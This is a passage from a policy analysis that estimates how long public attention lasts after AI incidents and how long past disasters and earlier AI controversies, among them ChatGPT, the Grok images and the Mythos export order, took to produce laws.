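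AI was also a hard issue to vote on. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey from the week before Hugging Face's disclosure, 51% of people said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the Rutgers series, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% by summer 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The overall share barely changed. Majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation.

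The public is already very worried about AI, so an incident would not have to persuade people that AI is dangerous. To hold their attention, the incident would have to move AI up their list of priorities, where the cost of living ranks first, and keep it there. The polls give little sign that events in the summer of 2026 did this.

### The rising baseline

AI is always in the news, so a count of AI stories after an incident also includes stories about product releases, share prices and political arguments over data centers. After an earthquake, by contrast, news about earthquakes falls back to almost nothing, so whatever remains is about that one.

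The background level of attention has also changed a great deal. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which covers 1986 to 2016, found that the share of news articles mentioning AI was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. The sixfold step after ChatGPT came later. Worldwide Google search interest in "artificial intelligence" and "ChatGPT" also climbed through mid-2025, according to the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2025).

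Product launches are especially hard to account for because they can renew worry as well as coverage. Pachal (2026), in *Every new AI launch is making the backlash worse*, argued in September 2026 that each better tool brings more hostility. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) provides some data for an earlier period, tracking Reddit discussion of AI companies week by week. The negative share of discussion about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, or 0.116 percentage points a week. Around the release of GPT-5 it jumped by 10.3 points, as much as in 89 weeks at that rate. Most OpenAI releases had far smaller effects, and discussion of Anthropic became more positive over time. An incident in the same month as a launch like GPT-5 could easily be blamed for the launch's effect.

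*Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reported in October 2026 that American searches for "AI" were declining while searches for "super intelligence", President Trump's new name for the technology, had tripled. Anyone using searches for "AI" to track attention after the breach would mistake some of this change in name for fading interest.

### Subtracting the baseline

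Treat the observed count O(t) as the sum of a baseline B(t), the AI news that would have appeared anyway, and the attention A(t) that the incident added:

A(t) = O(t) − B(t)

The window formula should use the half-life of A. Nobody can observe B after the incident, so it has to be projected from the trend in the weeks before. The Reddit study's method is useful for estimating that trend because it takes the median of the slopes between every pair of weeks, so a few extreme weeks have little influence.

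Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 AI stories a week, and that number grows by 20 each week. An incident then adds 1,600 stories in its peak week, and the number of extra stories halves each week after that.

| Weeks after peak | All AI stories | Projected baseline | Excess over projected baseline | Excess over a flat 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,600 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 1,820 | 1,020 | 800 | 820 |
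| 2 | 1,440 | 1,040 | 400 | 440 |
| 3 | 1,260 | 1,060 | 200 | 260 |
| 4 | 1,180 | 1,080 | 100 | 180 |

Without any subtraction, the count takes about 2.8 weeks to fall by half, nearly three times the true half-life. Subtracting a flat 1,000 works well at first, but between weeks 3 and 4 the excess seems to have a half-life of 1.9 weeks, because growth in AI news looks like a slow tail from the incident. This error matters because a genuine slow tail can add weeks to a window. If a company also launched a popular product in week 3 and drew 400 stories, the excess that week would be 600 instead of 200, and attention to the incident would appear to have rebounded.

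The half-life of DeepSeek's daily visits depends heavily on the choice of baseline. It is four days with nothing subtracted, and 3.1 days after subtracting the 8.2 million visits the site had on 25 January, before the peak. If visits eventually settled at 20 million a day because people kept using the product, the half-life of the temporary part was 1.8 days, which is close to the half-life of the early decline in attention after air crashes and earthquakes.

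Counting only stories that name the incident, or views of its own Wikipedia article, avoids some of this. For a large set of news events, *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) divides a year's total page views by the views on the peak day to get an "effective duration" in days. It uses page views rather than Google Trends because they are absolute numbers anyone can look up again, while Trends gives only relative scores. For simple exponential decay, the effective duration is about 1.44 times the half-life. But an article's ordinary traffic can inflate it. If that traffic is 2% of the peak, a year of it adds about seven days, and an event with a four-day half-life seems to last 13 days instead of six. Interest can also split between several articles on the same event, which makes each look smaller.

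Narrow counts miss stories that an incident caused but that don't mention it, which may include much of September's coverage. An incident can also permanently raise the baseline level of coverage, as ChatGPT's release did, and subtracting the new baseline then removes part of the effect. For a rule about the specific failure, such as a duty to report break-ins by AI agents, the narrow count is still the better guide to how long the pressure lasts. For a general AI law, total coverage of AI's risks may be closer to what a legislator notices, and a string of unrelated stories can keep that total high long after attention to the incident has faded.

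## How long past disasters took to produce laws

The dates of past laws give some idea of when a legislature will act, which counts of news stories and searches don't show. In 13 cases where a disaster or other shock led to a major law or treaty, the median time from the shock to enactment was 298 days, or about ten months. That figure leaves out disasters after which no law passed. With four of those included, the median rises to 512 days, or about 17 months, and about a third of the cases still had no law after two years.

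### Seventeen cases

Each row of the table pairs an event with one measure that could have followed from it. The launch of the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, and the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers both appear twice because each led to two very different laws.

Each delay runs from the day of the event to the day the head of state approved the law or a conference adopted the treaty. If the harm built up unnoticed, the delay starts when the harm became public news. For thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, that was the day the Washington Post ran a long story about it. The last four cases had produced no law or treaty after 24 months, and a later law would not change any of the shares calculated below.

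| Event | Law or treaty | Enactment lag | Text beforehand | Second shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | US financial rescue act, 3 October 2008 | 18 days | Partly: a contingency plan | Yes: more bank failures |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Patriot Act, 26 October 2001 | 45 days | Partly: older proposals | Yes: anthrax letters |
| Thalidomide, 15 July 1962 | US drug amendments, 10 October 1962 | 87 days | Yes: a bill | No |
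| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Two nuclear accident conventions, 26 September 1986 | 153 days | Partly: voluntary guidelines | No |
| Enron bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 30 July 2002 | 240 days | No | Yes: WorldCom |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 11 October 1937 | US drug act, 25 June 1938 | 257 days | Yes: a bill | No |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | US space act, 29 July 1958 | 298 days | No | Yes: two more Sputniks |
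| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | US education act, 2 September 1958 | 333 days | Yes: earlier bills | Yes: two more Sputniks |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 24 March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, 18 August 1990 | 512 days | Yes: a bill | Yes: ten more spills |
| Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, 21 July 2010 | 674 days | No | Yes: more bank failures |
| Bhopal gas leak, 2 December 1984 | US right-to-know act, 17 October 1986 | 684 days | No | Yes: West Virginia leak |
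| Boeing 737 MAX crash, 29 October 2018 | US aircraft certification act, 27 December 2020 | 790 days | No | Yes: second crash |
| Grenfell Tower fire, 14 June 2017 | UK Building Safety Act, 28 April 2022 | 1,779 days | No | Yes: smaller fires |
| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | Nuclear safety treaty | None within 24 months | No | No |
| Fukushima, 11 March 2011 | Nuclear safety treaty | None within 24 months | No | No |
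| Equifax data breach, 7 September 2017 | Comprehensive US data-security law | None within 24 months | Yes: earlier bills | Yes: other breaches |
| East Palestine derailment, 3 February 2023 | US rail-safety act | None within 24 months | Partly: older proposals | Yes: more derailments |

Some of the lags depend heavily on which event they are counted from. A German paediatrician announced his suspicions about thalidomide on 20 November 1961, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, and counting from that day gives 324 days instead of 87. Sarbanes-Oxley, which tightened the rules on company accounts after the Enron fraud, came 240 days after Enron's bankruptcy but only 35 days after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted fraud. The aircraft certification act came 658 days after the second 737 MAX crash.

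### How failures change the estimate

The median of the 13 lags is 298 days. A planner can use it to estimate how long a law will take if one passes, but just after an incident nobody knows whether one will.

Survival analysis handles this by treating a case without a law as unfinished, just as medical researchers treat patients who are still alive at the end of a study. For each period, it calculates the fraction of cases without a law at the start that still had none at the end. Multiplying those fractions together gives the share still without a law at the end of the last period.

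| Time since the event | Cases without a law at the start | Laws enacted | Share still without a law at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 months | 17 | 4 | 13/17 = 76% |
| 6 to 12 months | 13 | 4 | 13/17 × 9/13 = 53% |
| 12 to 24 months | 9 | 3 | 13/17 × 9/13 × 6/9 = 35% |

The estimated share enacted is therefore 24% by six months, 47% by 12 months and 65% by 24 months. Using only the 13 cases that produced a law would have given 31%, 62% and 85%. Counting only the first law after Sputnik and after Lehman changes the estimates little, to 27%, 47% and 60%.

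All 17 cases have at least 24 months of history, so simple counting would have given the same answer. The multiplication matters when a case is recent. Suppose the table had an eighteenth case, an accident nine months ago that has produced no law so far. Dropping it would discard nine months of evidence, and counting it as a case with no law after a year would assume that none will pass in the next three months. Survival analysis counts it for nine months and then removes it. Six of the laws in the table came within nine months and two more by month 12, so the share still without a law after a year would be 12/18 × 9/11, or 55%.

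In the table of periods, three of the nine cases with no law by the first anniversary got one in the following year.

These percentages are rough. Even if the 17 cases were a random sample, the true share after one year could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. The sample is also far from random, because most of these disasters are well known partly for the laws that followed. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article on lawmaking after crises, describes a familiar pattern in which an environmental crisis prompts Congress to act, and gives as examples the *Exxon Valdez*, Bhopal and Love Canal, a contaminated site whose discovery led to the Superfund clean-up law. All of these led to laws, and a disaster that didn't would be much less likely to come to mind. Wilkinson and colleagues write that crises frequently produce "governance of some kind". That may be true, but a handful of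 famous crises can't show how often it happens.

Nobody can say how many failures are missing, but it is easy to calculate how much they would matter. This table keeps the 13 successes and changes only the number of failures:

| Failures alongside the 13 successes | Enacted by 6 months | By 12 months | By 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 62% | 85% |
| 4 (the cases above) | 24% | 47% | 65% |
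| 13 (one per success) | 15% | 31% | 42% |
| 39 (three per success) | 8% | 15% | 21% |

School shootings in the United States seldom lead to new policy, which suggests that the lower rows are realistic for divisive issues. For an AI incident, 47% within a year is better read as an upper limit than as a central estimate.

The date of the event seems to matter a lot. Eleven of the 12 cases from before 2010 had a law within 24 months, but none of the five since then did. Legislatures may have become slower, but the older part of the list also probably leaves out more failures to legislate, because people remember recent ones more easily than those from the 1950s. Congress can still act fast, as it did in 2022, when President Biden signed a modest gun law 32 days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas.

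### Forty-five days: the Patriot Act

The Patriot Act gave US police and intelligence agencies wider surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Justice Department circulated a proposal in mid-September, according to *The USA PATRIOT Act*, a legal analysis for Congress (Doyle, 2002). The Senate passed its version on 11 October, and the House passed a different one the next day. Negotiators settled the differences without the usual conference between the two chambers. Both chambers passed the resulting text, and President Bush signed it on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks.

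Some of the ideas were older than the attacks. In 1995, after an earlier wave of terrorism, Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed wider surveillance powers in an amendment to another anti-terrorism bill. The Justice Department also had a list of changes it wanted, including a rule letting victims of computer break-ins ask the police to monitor the intruder.

Congress changed the proposal more than one might expect given how quickly it acted. Existing law allowed foreign-intelligence wiretaps only if gathering intelligence was "the" purpose. The Justice Department wanted "a" purpose to be enough, and Congress settled on "a significant purpose". Congress also let people sue the government for at least $10,000 over certain privacy violations, and it set many of the surveillance powers to expire on 31 December 2005. Members with doubts could therefore vote for those powers knowing that Congress would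 have to reconsider them.

### Eleven months: Sputnik and the education act

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. That day Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, sent a memo to its chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama. The Senate had passed bills for federal education funding in the previous three Congresses, but all had died in the House, according to the Senate history reproduced in STS Infrastructures' *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act* (2021). McClure suggested that an education bill might do better if its backers presented it as a defence measure, as the U.S. Senate's oral history *Stewart E. McClure* recounts.

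The House had a sponsor ready too in Representative Carl Elliott, also from Alabama. His staff were in South Dakota holding education hearings when the satellite went up. One of them recalls in WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* that Elliott phoned and told them to come home because "this is our chance to do something". Some historians quoted there think the crisis in American science was largely rhetoric, and that President Eisenhower knew the country's defences were strong. Eisenhower still said publicly that the country needed more scientists, and he sent Congress his own education plan in January 1958. He signed the National Defense Education Act on 2 September, according to DocsTeach, a US National Archives teaching site.

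Hill and Elliott had sponsors, hearings and several years of earlier bills, and the law still took 333 days after Sputnik. Its backers had to keep people linking Sputnik to schools for most of a year, long after the first few weeks of shock, when no one needed persuading. The Soviet Union launched two more satellites during that time, which helped them.

### No law: East Palestine and Three Mile Island

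A Norfolk Southern freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023. On 1 March, 26 days later, Ohio's two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the Railway Safety Act with several colleagues. President Biden backed the bill, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it by 16 votes to 11 on 10 May, 96 days after the derailment. The full Senate never voted on it, and it died when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 700 days after the derailment.

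After its first hundred days, the rail bill had sponsors from both parties, presidential support and a committee vote. To someone unfamiliar with Congress, it would have seemed more likely to pass than the oil-spill bill did at the same stage, but it did not become law. A quick committee vote on an AI bill is therefore not a reliable sign that the bill will pass.

The response to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 failed in a different way, because no government seriously pushed for a treaty. The accident frightened many people, and about 140,000 left the area. According to The Option Space, a newsletter that compares such disasters with possible AI warning shots, foreign governments mostly gathered information and reviewed their own plants. France and the Netherlands sent observers, Germany planned safety meetings, and the accident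 became a political issue in Sweden. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body for nuclear energy, reassessed its safety standards but left them voluntary.

According to the newsletter, Three Mile Island led to no treaty because it harmed nobody outside the United States and exposed faults that American regulators could fix alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission fixed some of them by reforming operator training and emergency planning, and by December 1979 the industry had set up its own inspection body. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators copied that body internationally.

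The same is true of the breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Congress had considered bills on data breaches since 2005, but it passed no comprehensive one in the two years after Equifax disclosed that hackers had taken the personal data of more than 140 million Americans. It did pass a smaller measure, which made it free to freeze credit files, as part of a banking bill it was already considering. That bill was signed 259 days after the disclosure.

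### Were the fast laws drafted beforehand?

Kingdon's theory predicts that laws pass quickly after a shock when a proposal already exists. The table gives this some support. Of the nine cases with at least some earlier text or planning, six produced a law within a year, compared with two of the eight cases with none. If earlier text or planning made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in nine.

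The result also depends on what counts as earlier text. Before the rescue act that followed Lehman there was only a contingency plan, and before the Chernobyl conventions there were only voluntary guidelines. If both cases are counted as having no earlier text, the shares become four of seven and four of ten, which hardly differ.

The content of the earlier texts is more informative than their number. By 1937 Congress had spent five years on a bill to replace the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, according to *Part II*, a history by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Then a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug for infections, in a poisonous liquid normally used as antifreeze, and sold it as a raspberry-flavoured medicine without testing its safety. More than 100 people died. No law required a safety test (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The FDA could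 seize the medicine only because it was called an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

The stalled bill passed within nine months of the first reports. But Congress added the section that would have prevented the deaths only after the disaster. That section required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The old bill already had sponsors and a place on the agenda, and several years of debate had settled its other provisions.

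Much the same happened in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought drugs cost too much and companies advertised them misleadingly. After the thalidomide scandal, he reintroduced his bill with new provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent a similar disaster, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Both chambers passed it unanimously on 2 October.

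Kefauver also helped to cause the scandal. His bill was losing momentum, and in July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide to revive it, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide*. University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch* gives much of the credit to the Washington Post's story that month about Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had refused to approve the drug. The drug's effects had been public in Germany for eight months, and the news broke widely in the United States when Kefauver was trying to revive his bill. The 87-day lag therefore overstates how fast Congress would respond to a disaster whose timing nobody had chosen.

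In Chernobyl's case, the preparation was mostly an existing institution, the IAEA, which in 1983 and 1984 had published guidelines on emergency assistance and on exchanging information about accidents (Szasz 1986, *International Atomic Energy Agency*). On 21 May, 25 days after the explosion, the agency's board asked for treaties. Experts from 62 countries met from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on two texts, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). One requires a country to warn others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries can ask for help. The agency's member states adopted both on 26 September.

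The Option Space says this probably could not have happened nearly as fast without the IAEA, which both the Soviet Union and Western countries already belonged to. That seems right, but the conventions also required little. They did not set safety standards for reactors, countries could opt out of the procedures for settling disputes, and the notification convention needed the consent of only three countries to take effect. A treaty restricting how countries ran their reactors would presumably have taken much longer, even with the same institution and experts.

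Two laws passed within a year of the events that prompted them, although neither had been drafted beforehand. Eisenhower's science advisers recommended a civilian space agency in February 1958, he asked Congress for one in April, and he signed the law on 29 July, according to Astronomy's *July 29, 1958* (2026). The drafters had existing expertise to draw on, since NASA credits a leading role to the general counsel of the aeronautics agency that became its core. The other law, Sarbanes-Oxley, was also written after the event, in this case Enron's collapse. A congressman had introduced the oil-spill bill eight days before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, but it still took 17 months to become law. Having a text beforehand seems to help, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing a law within a year.

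### What second shocks did

Twelve of the 17 cases had a second shock, and five of those twelve produced a law within a year, compared with three of the five cases without one. A bill that takes longer to pass leaves more time for another accident, so this difference does not mean that second shocks slow laws down.

The oil-spill law is the best case to study because NOAA's *30 Years Ago*, a chronology from the US ocean and weather agency, dates each spill alongside each vote. Three more ships spilled oil on 23 and 24 June 1989, and Hurricane Hugo released another million gallons in September. The House passed its bill by 375 votes to 5 on 9 November, and the Senate passed a different version on 19 November, 240 days after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Both chambers had now voted for a law, but agreeing on one text took another 272 days, more than half of the time between that spill and the law.

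Six more spills happened in that second stretch or just before it, in places that included New Jersey, California and the Gulf of Mexico. All were smaller than the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and most were much smaller. They may still have helped by giving members from several coasts a reason to want the dispute finished. But the November votes were already so lopsided that the spills can hardly have changed many minds about whether to legislate. If they mattered, they probably did so by making delay more embarrassing.

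WorldCom's fraud came to light at an unusually good time for supporters of Sarbanes-Oxley, because Congress had already had time to draft the bill after Enron's collapse. The House had passed one version in April 2002, and the Senate Banking Committee approved a stronger one on 18 June. WorldCom admitted its fraud a week later, which put pressure on Congress to finish the bill, and President Bush signed it on 30 July.

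After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, a similar leak at a plant in West Virginia raised concern about whether American towns were ready for one, according to EPA's *More on EPCRA*. Congress responded with a law that makes companies tell communities about dangerous chemicals nearby. It passed in October 1986 as part of a bill renewing Superfund. The aircraft certification act that followed the 737 MAX crashes also passed as part of a larger bill, the December 2020 spending package. Neither measure needed its own slot on the legislative calendar, which may be why both could still pass about two years after the first leak or crash.

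### What became of the fastest laws

The financial rescue act is the fastest law in the table, and it shows how far a shock can move what is politically possible. Phillip Swagel, then a senior Treasury economist, recalls that in early 2008 there was "little desire on anyone's part to put public money on the table" for housing. Swagel (2009) describes one proposal after another that failed for this reason. The Treasury nevertheless began to prepare for something worse. In February, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff to work out options with the Federal Reserve, according to Brookings (2018). Two months later, Swagel and a colleague showed the Federal Reserve's chairman a memo they called "Break the Glass", according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

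Lehman failed five months after that meeting. The House rejected the first version of the rescue on 29 September, stock prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised version four days later. The law authorised up to $700 billion, mainly to buy troubled assets from banks. On 14 October, 11 days after it passed, the government announced that it would instead put $250 billion directly into banks, using what Davis Polk's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008) called extraordinary discretion. Congress had passed the law quickly by leaving most of the decisions to the Treasury. Such a law helps an agency that already knows what it wants to do, but the agency may use the power in ways that others oppose.

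The Patriot Act's expiry dates were a weak check. Congress first postponed the deadline from 31 December 2005 to 10 March 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*, and then made most of the expiring powers permanent. The powers remained after the fear that had made them possible faded, much as Downs expected of institutions created in a burst of public interest.

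The 1962 drug amendments lasted too. The FDA approved an average of 46 new single drugs a year before them and fewer than 16 a year in the decade after, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide*. Critics blamed the new requirement to prove that a drug works, though approvals would also be expected to fall if the old rules had let through drugs that did not work. The Chernobyl notification convention took effect on 27 October 1986, a month after its adoption, and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

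## How long earlier AI shocks took to produce rules

AI events before July 2026 led to laws about as quickly as oil spills, drug scandals and other past disasters did. In the four cases below in which AI harmed particular people and a legislature passed a statute in response, the enactment lag ran from 187 to 480 days. The median was 278 days, compared with 298 for the disasters that produced laws. Statutes on the general safety of powerful AI models took longer: the EU's came 561 days after ChatGPT's release, and California's came nearly three years after it.

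| Event | Rule | Kind of rule | Carried by | Enactment lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | US export-control order, 12 June 2026 | Executive act | Existing export law | 3 days |
| Grok images, 2 January 2026 | EU nudification ban, 8 July 2026 | EU amendment | A bill with a deadline | 187 days |
| Lawsuit over a chatbot user's death, 22 October 2024 | New York companion-chatbot law, 9 May 2025 | State law | The state budget | 199 days |
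| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | President Biden's AI order, 30 October 2023 | Executive act | Existing presidential powers | 334 days |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Voluntary declaration | A summit | 336 days |
| Lawsuit over a chatbot user's death, 22 October 2024 | California's SB 243, 13 October 2025 | State law | Its own bill | 356 days |
| Taylor Swift deepfakes, 25 January 2024 | US TAKE IT DOWN Act, 19 May 2025 | National law | Its own bill | 480 days |
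| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | EU rules for general-purpose models, 13 June 2024 | EU law | A bill pending since 2021 | 561 days |
| No single incident | California's SB 53, 29 September 2025 | State law | Its own bill | Nothing to count from |

This list, like the list of disasters, is biased toward successes. Several bills that responded to the same events failed, and using 278 days as a forecast would ignore them.

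### ChatGPT and the first general rules

The Option Space treats ChatGPT's release as a kind of early warning shot because, although it harmed nobody, it suddenly made AI's abilities obvious to politicians and the public. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

When ChatGPT was released, the EU was already working on the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by what people used them for, which suited a CV-screening tool better than a model that could do almost anything. National governments had started drafting rules for "general-purpose" AI before the release, and on 6 December 2022, six days after it, they agreed a position that included some. ChatGPT gave the European Parliament a reason to go further in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy tried that November to replace binding duties with codes of conduct, but negotiators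 reached a deal in December, and the law was finished in June 2024.

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That was 1,341 days after ChatGPT's release, and more than half of those days came after the law was signed.

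Measures that needed no legislature came sooner. President Biden's order made developers of the largest models tell the government about their safety tests. Two days after he signed it, countries including the United States and China endorsed a declaration on AI risk at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, around the same time. But the declaration was not binding, and Biden's order lasted 448 days. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, as Mondaq, a legal news site, notes.

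### Two laws on sexual images

In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images made with AI) of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. One post drew tens of millions of views before X removed it. Ordinary people had been victims for longer. Senator Ted Cruz argued for a federal law largely by telling the story of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her in October 2023.

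Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 18 June 2024, 145 days after the Swift images. Congress had considered earlier bills on real intimate images, so the basic approach was familiar. The Senate passed the bill unanimously that December, and congressional leaders put its text into a year-end spending package but dropped it when the package collapsed. Both chambers had to start again in the new Congress, and President Trump signed the law five months after the collapse.

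The Act makes it a crime to publish such images, real or fake, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It places no duty on the companies whose AI makes the images, and it does not let victims sue the people who made them. A separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would have allowed such lawsuits. Senators introduced it within a week of the Swift images, and the Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

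The Grok scandal, which became major news on 2 January 2026, produced a law much faster. Users generated thousands of nude images, some of them of minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

The EU could add a ban on such tools to a bill it was already considering for other reasons. On 19 November 2025, 44 days before the story broke, the Commission had proposed a "digital omnibus" to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its duties. Ireland told the other governments that it supported using the omnibus for the ban (Council of the EU, 2026). Parliament added a ban to its version in March by 569 votes to 45, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*.

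The omnibus was in effect a must-pass bill, because without it, duties for high-risk AI systems would have started to apply on 2 August 2026, before the technical standards were ready. Supporters of the ban therefore did not have to persuade anyone to find time for a new law. The omnibus took effect on 27 July, as the law firm Cooley notes.

The ban covers realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented, and AI-made child sexual abuse material. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that sells a general image tool breaks the ban only if such images are a foreseeable result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break it only if they make the images on purpose. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, 334 days after the story broke. The week before, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still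 had no proper framework for enforcing it, The Brussels Times reported.

The same law postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Arba Kokalari, one of its two lead negotiators in Parliament, said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote. The Grok scandal opened a window for one ban while the EU was loosening its other AI rules, so a planner should be careful about treating anger over one AI harm as support for AI regulation in general.

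### Deaths linked to companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot made by Character.AI. Few people knew of the case until his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on 22 October. California's lag is therefore counted from the lawsuit, since legislators could not have responded to the case before they heard of it. The lag is 356 days by that count and would be 593 if counted from his death.

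State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 exactly 100 days after the lawsuit. The bill had already passed the state Senate when, on 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill 48 days later. As with WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the second shock came when a bill was already in progress.

SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits and a ban on unpredictable rewards designed to keep users talking before passing the bill. Newsom signed it and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from many such chatbots.

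New York took a little over half as long to respond to the same kind of harm. It put its rules for companion chatbots into the state budget, which legislators had to pass anyway.

### California's general safety law

No single incident led to SB 53, California's law on the most powerful models. It followed a failed bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, SB 1047 would have required its developer to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut the model down. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Opponents included large technology companies, start-ups and some academics. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used.

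Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise him, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to match. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, audits and special liability for catastrophes. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto and 600 days after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

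Supporters of SB 53 got a law without a frightening event to keep in the news. They succeeded because they had a written bill, had a governor who had publicly promised to work on the issue, and were willing to accept much less than they first wanted. New York passed its own law on powerful models that December.

### Three days: the order against Mythos

The fastest response, from the US Commerce Department, took three days. Anthropic released two models on Tuesday 9 June 2026 (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). It offered Mythos 5 only to selected users because of the model's hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a limited version, to everybody. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive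 to suspend access*). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

As far as is publicly known, nobody had been harmed. The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, described it as a route to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both accounts and calls the facts murky.

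The department could act in three days because it used existing powers. Under export law, it can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. It is doubtful whether the power covers a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order cited a provision about military intelligence in a short list of countries but applied to nearly all foreigners. Regulators had also treated cloud computing as a service outside export law. A company sued on 23 June.

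The order ended without the case being settled. The government restored some access to Mythos about two weeks after the order, according to Fortune (2026). It withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to steps that included looking for security risks and dealing with them, DW reported. The order lasted 18 days and left no general standard for when a government may stop a release.

Ten days before the administration's order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, President Trump signed a more general one. In it, he asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the text expressly rules out using the order to create a licensing system, according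 to the law firm Alston & Bird.

### Why narrow harms got statutes

The lag depends partly on the kind of rule. ChatGPT's release led to an executive order and a voluntary declaration in about 11 months and to an EU law in about 18. But lags also vary a lot within each kind. One executive act took 3 days and another took 334, while one EU law took 187 days and another took 561. This is partly because some officials could use an existing power or a bill that was about to pass, while others had to create something new.

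Executive acts were also easier to undo. Biden's order and the order against Anthropic are no longer in effect, while all the statutes in the table remain in force. However, the EU postponed parts of the AI Act before they applied.

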